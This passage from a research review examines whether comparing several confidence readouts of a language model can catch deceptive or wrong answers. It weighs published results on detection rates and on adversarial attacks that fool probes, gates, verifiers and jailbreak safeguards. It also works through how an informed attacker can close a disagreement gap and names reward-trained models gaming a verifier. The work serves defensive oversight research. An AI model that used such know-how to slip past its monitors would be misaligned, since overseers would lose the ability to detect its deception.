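The drawback was many false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar text. The activation detector flagged nearly every Swahili conversation. Adding 20 harmless Swahili examples to its reference data reduced the false alarm rate on Swahili text to 7.6% without lowering the share of misbehaviour caught, but the researchers knew which kind of harmless text to add.

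The gains were also uneven, and smallest for some kinds of deception. Adding both detectors to one guard raised the share of scheming cases caught from 37.1% to 51.4%. For lies about a missing or failed tool, the share rose only from 0.6% to 0.7%. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few suspicious words barely change it.

### Using a second model's activations

Errors that a model repeats in every sample make comparing readouts especially difficult, because all the model's main readouts do worse on them. In 2025, Tan and colleagues tried to catch such errors with a second model. They passed the first model's answer to a verifier model and trained a probe on the verifier's activations. They then took a weighted average of this probe's score and the score of a probe on the first model, with weight λ on the verifier's probe.

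The combination did better for all four models on both question sets. Its AUROC on repeated errors was higher by 0.015 to 0.082 when the researchers trained and tested the probes on the same question set, and by 0.050 to 0.100 when they tested them on the other set.

Tan and colleagues were motivated by the observation that different models often repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6%. Gorbett and colleagues found strongly correlated errors, but on a different task. Two readers judging a fixed false claim can only be wrong by accepting it, while a model answering freely can be wrong in many ways. The 9.6% also excludes questions on which Llama gave a different wrong answer or repeated the same error less consistently.

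Comparing four verifiers helps separate the effects of diversity and accuracy. The first model was Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on repeated errors in science questions.

| Verifier | AUROC of verifier's probe alone | AUROC of combination | Weight on verifier, λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |
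| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |

The small verifiers had less accurate probes than the first model, yet adding them helped, so they must have contributed different information. The large verifiers gave better results mainly because their probes were more accurate. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best weight on the verifier's probe was 1.00, so the combination ignored the first model's probe. An overseer with access to a much stronger model may gain more by relying on that model's probe than by looking for disagreement between the two models.

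### What carries over to several readouts of one model

Gorbett and colleagues compare the same kind of reader across two models, whereas the proposal under test compares different readouts of one model. The shared-error formula and its bounds still apply because they need only two accept-or-reject verdicts on the same answers. The consistency floor also applies if both readouts can produce a verdict on each claim in a pair. The measured rates, such as 13.3% and 9.1%, do not carry over to different readouts of one model.

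The rates for one model could be higher or lower. Its readouts depend on the same weights and input, so a misconception or a forged document could make them all wrong. But they also measure different things, which helped when Feng and colleagues combined a guard with a detector based on the guard's own activations.

Token probability and sampling consistency both accept the errors that Chauhan's scheme calls entrenched, so the share of these errors is a direct estimate of how often both readouts fail together. Entrenched errors made up well over half of the responses to questions without an answer. This is far above the rates of shared error for pairs of models, though the questions were unusually difficult.

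A probe may add more to the output of the same model. Gorbett and colleagues compared probes with outputs on the half of the claims where each model's output was most confident. On popular misconceptions, where 39% of these confident verdicts were wrong, the median AUROC was 0.18 higher for mass-mean probes than for outputs, and 0.30 higher for logistic probes. On the three datasets with longer texts, the median advantage was between 0.01 and 0.12. The probes were most useful where the models were often confidently wrong, which is also where an overseer most needs help. But a higher AUROC could again come from accuracy alone, and this comparison did not measure how many errors the probe and the output shared.

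Studies that combine several readouts of one model generally report modest gains:

- *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) combined four measures from a single run of a mathematics model. The AUROC for predicting correct answers rose from 0.844 for the best new measure to 0.878 for all four. Across eight settings, adding that measure to the other three improved the result by between 0.001 and 0.023.
- Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, averaged the rankings from sampling consistency, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 difficult science questions. The average's correlation with correctness was 0.30, compared with 0.31 for sampling consistency alone. With so few questions, a moderate gain or loss could have gone unnoticed.
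- *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) combined stated confidence with sampling consistency. The gain was largest when the two were least correlated, which was with few samples and on mathematics problems. Drawing more samples made the two readouts more alike and reduced the benefit of combining them.

These studies concern honest errors. Dingeto tested models that hid what they knew, and combining an output-based detector with an internal one also raised AUROC by only a few hundredths.

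The effective-votes formula gives a rough estimate of how much more readouts would help. Four equally accurate readouts with an average error correlation of 0.3 would be worth 2.1 independent votes. At a correlation of 0.6, they would be worth 1.4.

Better still, an overseer could set a cutoff for each readout and count the known deceptive answers that both miss. None of the studies discussed so far reports this count for a belief report and a truth probe, but an example shows how much it matters. When Asad and colleagues asked Qwen again about its MASK answers, low reported belief flagged 69% of the deceptive answers and 6% of the others. Suppose a probe flagged 60% of the deceptive answers and 5% of the others, and the overseer reviewed every answer that either readout flagged.

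| Overlap of the missed answers | Deceptive answers missed by both | Deceptive answers caught by either |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12% | 88% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 19% | 81% |
| As large as possible | 31% | 69% |

The probe would therefore add between 0 and 19 percentage points to the share of deceptive answers caught. If 100 of 10,000 answers were deceptive, and the correlation between the two readouts' errors were 0.3 on both deceptive and other answers, the probe would catch about 12 more deceptive answers and raise about 310 more false alarms. The share of alarms that were real would fall from about 10% to 8%. The probe could add less if an attacker looked for answers that both readouts miss.

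## Whether attacks carry over between readouts, and what an informed attacker can do

An attacker who knows about a disagreement score does not have to move every readout. In the treaty example, the token probability, the ten samples and the stated confidence already support the false answer, and only the probe disagrees. Raising the probe's score would remove the disagreement, and even a partial rise might be enough. Let G be the gap between two readouts in standard deviations, T the alarm threshold, and m₁ and m₂ the furthest the attacker can move each readout. The alarm will sound whatever the attacker does only if

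G − (m₁ + m₂) > T

The treaty answer had a gap of 4.5 standard deviations. With a threshold of 3, the attacker has to narrow the gap by 1.5, which means raising the probe's score from 0.20 to about 0.43.

The fourth premise can therefore fail in two ways. First, an attack aimed at one readout may transfer, meaning that it also moves the others in the same direction, so no gap opens. Second, the attacker may be able to close an existing gap by adjusting one readout alone.

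### Attacks on confidence that leave the answer unchanged

The fullest evidence on both questions comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) studied four open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three question sets. For each of the twelve pairings of model and question set, they used 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. The attacker had full access to the model and could make small changes to the image, but every character of the answer had to stay the same. The attacker tried to lower the model's confidence in right answers and raise it in wrong ones.

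The researchers attacked seven readouts: token probability, three probes, two measures of how stable the activations are under small disturbances, and a combination of readouts. Without an attack, the median AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and question set. With the attack, the AUROC fell below 0.5 in 83 of the 84 cases, and the exception scored 0.520, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The medians fell to 0.09 or lower, meaning the readouts ranked wrong answers above right ones almost every time.

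For these results, the attacker knew which answers were right. When the attacker relied on the model's own confidence instead, the AUROCs of the two probes tested this way still fell to between 0.26 and 0.46.

The 83 cases do not show that an attacker can move all seven readouts at once. For each readout, the researchers used whichever altered version of an image did the most damage, and a version that misled a probe may not have misled token probability. They also did not test a disagreement score or aim any attack at repeated sampling, and they left stated confidence out of their main results. The comparison between a belief report and a probe, which looked most promising for detecting deception, therefore remains untested.

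The study does show that an attacker with this much access can adjust a single readout. On the GQA question set, the attacks moved one probe's score by an average of 0.21 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the model. Hiding the treaty answer would require an increase of about 0.23.

An attack can change a probe's reading while leaving the model's output almost unchanged. In a further test, Khanmohammadi and colleagues limited how far the attack could shift the probabilities of all possible next tokens. At the looser of two limits, an average of 62% of the attack's effect on one probe survived, and 69% of its effect on another. For Gemma 3 12B, this limit was tight enough that sampled replies varied no more than they normally do, yet 83% to 93% of the effect on the first probe survived. An attacker trying to hide a confident falsehood would want to change only the probe's reading,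 because the token probabilities and the samples already support the answer.

These attacks required control of the image, full access to the model and a separate search for each image. A single alteration applied to every image had little more effect than random noise. Attacks on text are probably more limited, because text can only change in discrete steps, while pixel values can change very slightly. Obadinma and Zhu's attacks on stated confidence, for example, had no effect on most questions.

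### From one readout to another

To measure transfer, Khanmohammadi and colleagues built a gate, a rule that accepts an answer if its confidence score is above a cutoff. The score came mainly from the model's hidden states (activations). They set the cutoff so that the gate accepted 10% of wrong answers without an attack, then left it unchanged. The table gives the share of wrong answers that went from rejected to accepted. In each cell, the left figure is for an attack aimed at token probability, and the right figure is for one aimed at the gate.

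| Model | GQA | VQAv2 | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 2B | 47% / 71% | 43% / 62% | 85% / 89% |
| Molmo2 4B | 40% / 51% | 40% / 48% | 11% / 37% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 45% / 70% | 34% / 58% | 75% / 78% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4% / 22% | 7% / 23% | 10% / 48% |

In eight of the twelve combinations, the attack on token probability had at least 58% of the effect of an attack on the gate. In the other four, including all three for Gemma, it had 20% to 30%. Attacks can therefore transfer strongly between readouts of the same model, but transfer varies too much for an overseer to assume that it will or won't happen.

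A disagreement score is less useful when an attack on one readout carries over strongly to the other. When the attack raised InternVL's token probability for a wrong answer on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions, the gate's score usually rose past the cutoff too, so the two readouts would have agreed. On Gemma, the same attack would more often have left token probability high and the gate's score low, and comparing them might have caught it. An attacker who targeted Gemma's gate could still get more answers through, but the study does not report how that affected token probability.

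Some of this transfer may occur because the gate takes the attacked readout as an input. Khanmohammadi and colleagues describe the gate's score as a combination of the individual readouts, so if token probability is one of them, an attack on it changes the score even if the activations hardly change.

The attacks also made the gate harmful. Without an attack, InternVL answered 89.5% of POPE questions correctly, and 96.1% of the answers that passed the gate were correct. The attack on token probability reduced the latter figure to 65.4%, so an overseer would have done better to accept every answer.

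Results were more favourable on long answers, which had a median length of 77 to 97 tokens for three of the models and about 26 tokens for Molmo. Attacks on token probability still worked on all four models, reducing its AUROC to 0.08 for InternVL and 0.35 for LLaVA. Attacks on the two probes mostly failed on those two models, where the probes' AUROCs stayed between 0.58 and 0.62, compared with 0.62 to 0.70 without an attack. On Gemma and Molmo, the probes fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. A gap between token probability and a probe might therefore expose an attack on InternVL and LLaVA. But token probability was close to guessing on these long answers even without an attack, so it would provide a poor baseline.

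An attack that isn't aimed at the readouts can also make one of them less accurate without harming the others. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) compared four readouts as detectors of wrong tool calls by AI agents, using attacks meant to mislead the agents. Under one attack, the AUROC of the probe on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.695 to 0.431. Token entropy, token probability and sampling consistency scored between 0.730 and 0.758, slightly better than without the attack.

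Here the readouts moved unevenly, as the second premise requires, but the probe was the one that failed, so an overseer who trusted it over the other three would have drawn the wrong conclusion. This happened in only one of the twelve combinations of model and condition. In the other eleven, the probe scored between 0.575 and 0.731, and none of its differences from the other readouts remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

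### Why retraining the probes did not help

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried to train probes that resist the attack. For all twelve combinations, they penalised each probe for changing its score when an altered image left the answer unchanged. Stronger penalties generally made the probes more robust but less informative. For Gemma on POPE, going from the lightest penalty to the strongest raised the AUROC under attack from 0.061 to 0.385 but lowered the AUROC without an attack from 0.865 to 0.629.

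An invented example shows how this trade-off arises. Suppose a probe can use two features of the activations, A and B, each with a standard deviation of 1 among right answers and among wrong ones. If right answers score d higher on average and the attacker can shift any answer's score by m, the worst attack lowers every right answer's score by m and raises every wrong answer's by m, which changes the average difference from d to d − 2m. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(difference / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

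| Feature | Difference, d | Largest shift, m | AUROC without attack | Difference under attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.92 | −4.0 | 0.002 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.64 | +0.1 | 0.53 |

A probe trained for accuracy will rely on feature A, which predicts whether the answer is right but is easy for the attacker to move. A probe trained for robustness has to rely on feature B, which is harder to move but only weakly predicts whether the answer is right. Training changes only the probe's weights on these features. It cannot make A harder to move, because A comes from the frozen network.

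Before training the probes, the researchers set two criteria for success. A probe had to reach an AUROC above 0.55 under attack, and its AUROC on clean images had to beat that of a guess based only on the answer's wording. No probe met both criteria. The closest, for LLaVA on POPE, had an AUROC of 0.755 without an attack and 0.536 with one. The researchers did not try retraining the network, which might produce activations that are both informative and hard for an attacker to change.

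### From one model to another

Attacks carried over much less well between models. Khanmohammadi and colleagues altered images to attack the token probability of Gemma or LLaVA, then gave the same images to the other three models. The attack lowered the AUROC of the targeted model's token probability by 0.44 to 0.76. The largest loss in any other model was 0.051, and most were below 0.03. The attacks targeted only two models, but the difference from transfer within a model is large.

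This suggests checking answers with a second model, called a verifier. The researchers gave the verifier the image, question and answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They tested twelve pairs of answering model and verifier. The attacker always had full access to the answering model, but their access to the verifier varied. The second column gives examples of people who might have each kind of access, and the last two columns give the verifier's average AUROC.

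| Access to the verifier | Who might have it | All 12 pairs | 9 pairs with an exact attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| None | The author of a document that the model retrieves | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Its yes-or-no decisions | A customer who sees which answers it rejects | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Its scores | A customer who sees its confidence | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Everything | Someone with a copy of the verifier | 0.287 | 0.223 |

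For the three pairs missing from the last column, the full-access attack used an inexact version of the verifier's image processing, so it was weaker than it should have been.

The attacker appeared to do worse when it could see the verifier's decisions than when it had no access, probably because of how the test without access was scored. For each question in that test, the researchers counted the most damaging result among the original image and the altered versions made for the answering model. A real attacker who couldn't see the verifier would not know which version to choose, so the figure of 0.571 overstates what such an attacker could do.

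On the images from that test, the answering model's own internal readout had an AUROC of about 0.05. The two models' confidence would often have disagreed, and the verifier's would have been more reliable. But the verifier was weak even before the attack, and in two of the twelve pairs it did no better than guessing on untouched images. Disagreement with such a weak verifier would be common in normal use and would rarely mean that anything was wrong.

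More accurate verifiers were harder to defeat. An attacker who saw only decisions could reverse about half of them. The decisions that held were those with the highest confidence, because small changes to the image couldn't move the verifier's score past the cutoff. The first reversal took a median of 132 queries with the strongest verifier, compared with 52 to 63 for weaker ones.

### Three readers and an attacker who can aim

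Suppose three readouts each miss 20% of deceptive answers, and a person reviews any answer that at least one of them flags. If the misses are independent, all three readouts miss only 0.8% of deceptive answers (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but if they all miss the same answers, the figure stays at 20% and using three readouts catches no more deception than using one.

Between these extremes, let c be the chance that an answer which has got past one reader also gets past the next, and assume it is the same at both steps. The share that gets past all three is then

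0.20 × c²

| Chance of getting past the next reader, c | Share that gets past all three |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (independent) | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.0% |
| 0.8 | 12.8% |
| 1.0 (misses coincide) | 20.0% |

In ordinary use, c depends on how much the readers' errors overlap, as the shared-error formula describes. An attacker can raise c by looking for answers that all three readers miss. Even if the misses are independent, an attacker who can try 100 unrelated falsehoods has a 55% chance of getting at least one past all three readers, since 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ = 0.55.

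The share of answers that get past all three readers can also exceed 20%, because that limit holds only if each reader still misses no more than 20%. Suppose the attacker can alter inputs so that each reader misses 80% of the same set of answers. Each reader then catches 20%, so together they catch at most 60%, and at least 40% get past all three.

These calculations require measurements on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

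- whether separate attacks, each aimed at one safeguard, succeed on the same tasks;
- whether a single input gets past several safeguards;
- how often an attack on the complete system succeeds.

In the vision-language study, the 83 cases concern separate attacks, while the gate experiment tests a single input against two readouts. The most relevant test of the fourth premise would be an attack on both a complete set of readouts and the rule that compares them.

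Alotaibi and Ahmed took all three measurements for seven safeguards against jailbreaks, using 100 harmful requests. Two independent runs of one attack on an unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from this level, so two different safeguards were not measurably more diverse than two runs of one attack. However, the typical uncertainty interval was 0.34 wide, so the study could have missed moderate diversity. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered regardless of the safeguard.

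Measuring the safeguards one at a time made the complete system look better than it was. These measurements predicted that the system would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. In every comparison with enough data, they also underestimated how often attacks succeeded. One safeguard, a linear probe, separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the prompts written by an attacker who knew about it.

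### Mismatch detectors against attackers who know about them

No published study appears to have used an adaptive adversary to test a score that measures disagreement among several of a language model's confidence readouts. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) comes nearest. It studied a robot-control model that writes a plan before it acts, along with a checker that compares the plan with the user's instruction.

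The checker detected a simple corruption of the plan with an AUROC of 0.996. Its AUROC fell to 0.493 against an attacker who had adapted to the checker and to 0.259 against one who had adapted more fully. In live runs, the checker flagged 98.9% of runs under the simple attack but 5.5% under the adapted attack, slightly below its false-alarm rate of 6.3%. The adapted attack disrupted the robot's tasks as much as the simple one did.

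Attackers who altered the robot's camera image did not need to adapt to the checker, which detected these attacks with an AUROC of at most 0.69. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to the altered image affecting both of the things being compared, so that they change together and still match.

The researchers then added a second monitor, which looks for unusual movements. They report that no weighting of the two monitors raised the robot's success rate under attack. But they counted any run that a monitor stopped as a failure, so the success rate could not have improved. The alarm rates are more informative. The movement monitor alone stopped 19.8% of attacked runs with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, and an equal mix of the two stopped 27.7% with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. The equal mix stopped more attacked runs but more than doubled the false-alarm rate, so these figures do not show a clear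 benefit from combining the monitors.

Other detectors have held up better, especially where avoiding detection weakened the attack:

- Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested whether an image classifier's verdict survives mild changes such as blurring. This consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the classifier's confidence. An attacker who also aimed at the consistency score could avoid detection, but succeeded in changing the verdict much less often.
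- *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) tested robots that predict future images before acting. Avoiding a detector based on the predictor's consistency with itself cut the attack's measured effect from 0.279 to 0.064.
- *AdROD* (2026) describes a varied ensemble of object detectors for self-driving cars. An attacker who took account of how the ensemble uses its members' uncertainty did no better than one who did not.

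Comparing readouts is a stronger defense if an attacker has to give something up to close the gap. Someone attacking an image classifier wants to change the verdict, and the change tends to make the verdict unstable. Someone promoting a false answer may want the answer to stay exactly as it is. The vision-language attacks moved the probes while keeping the answer fixed, so this attacker might give up very little on short answers. However, those wrong answers were the model's own mistakes. The study did not test the harder task of causing the false answer as well as hiding it.

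A defence can also look strong until it is tested against attacks designed to defeat it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues averaged a probe's score over several noisy copies of each image. The averaged score had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.78 against attacks designed for the ordinary probe, but between 0.10 and 0.20 against attacks that took the averaging into account.

### Different methods and restricted access

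An overseer can make an attack harder by using different kinds of readout or by restricting what the attacker can access. These two defenses are easy to confuse because adding a second model usually does both.

Combining different detection methods can help even if none of them is secret. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested pairs of detectors for blocking jailbreaks and found that pairing a probe with a separate classifier improved robustness more than pairing two classifiers of different sizes. All the detectors were trained on the same kind of data, so the gain probably came from what the probe measures. The results may somewhat overstate how well every pair performs, because the researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test data.

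The benefit also depends on how the system combines its parts. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that use several image encoders at once and found them only about as robust as their weakest encoder. An attacker may need to mislead only one part if every part contributes to the same answer, but has to get past every readout if any one of them can raise an alarm. Each extra readout also adds false alarms.

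In the vision-language study, an attacker with full access defeated probes, token probability, stability measures and most verifiers on short answers. The same kind of attacker did much less damage without access to the verifier, so restricting access mattered more in this study than the choice of method.

Keeping the choice of readout secret is a weaker barrier. The attack on token probability did not use the gate, yet it got up to 85% of wrong answers past the gate. If the model's weights are public, an attacker could also train a similar probe and practise attacks on it. An attacker who can change the weights can train the model itself to defeat known probes, as *CORVUS* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2026) showed.

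A separate verifier gives the overseer more ways to defend against attacks. The overseer can keep the verifier's weights on another server, show users only whether it accepted an answer, and limit how often anyone can submit near-copies of the same input. The drop from 0.601 to 0.480 when the attacker could see scores instead of decisions is a reason not to display the verifier's confidence.

Training can also undo this separation. If developers reward a model for scoring well on the verifier, the training process has access to that score even if no outsider does. The model might learn to produce answers that the verifier accepts, whether or not they are true. Developers who want to use the verifier to detect deception would therefore do better to keep its scores out of training.

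A forged document could mislead both the answering model and the verifier, even if the forger has access to neither. To catch the error, the verifier needs a source of information that the forger cannot change.
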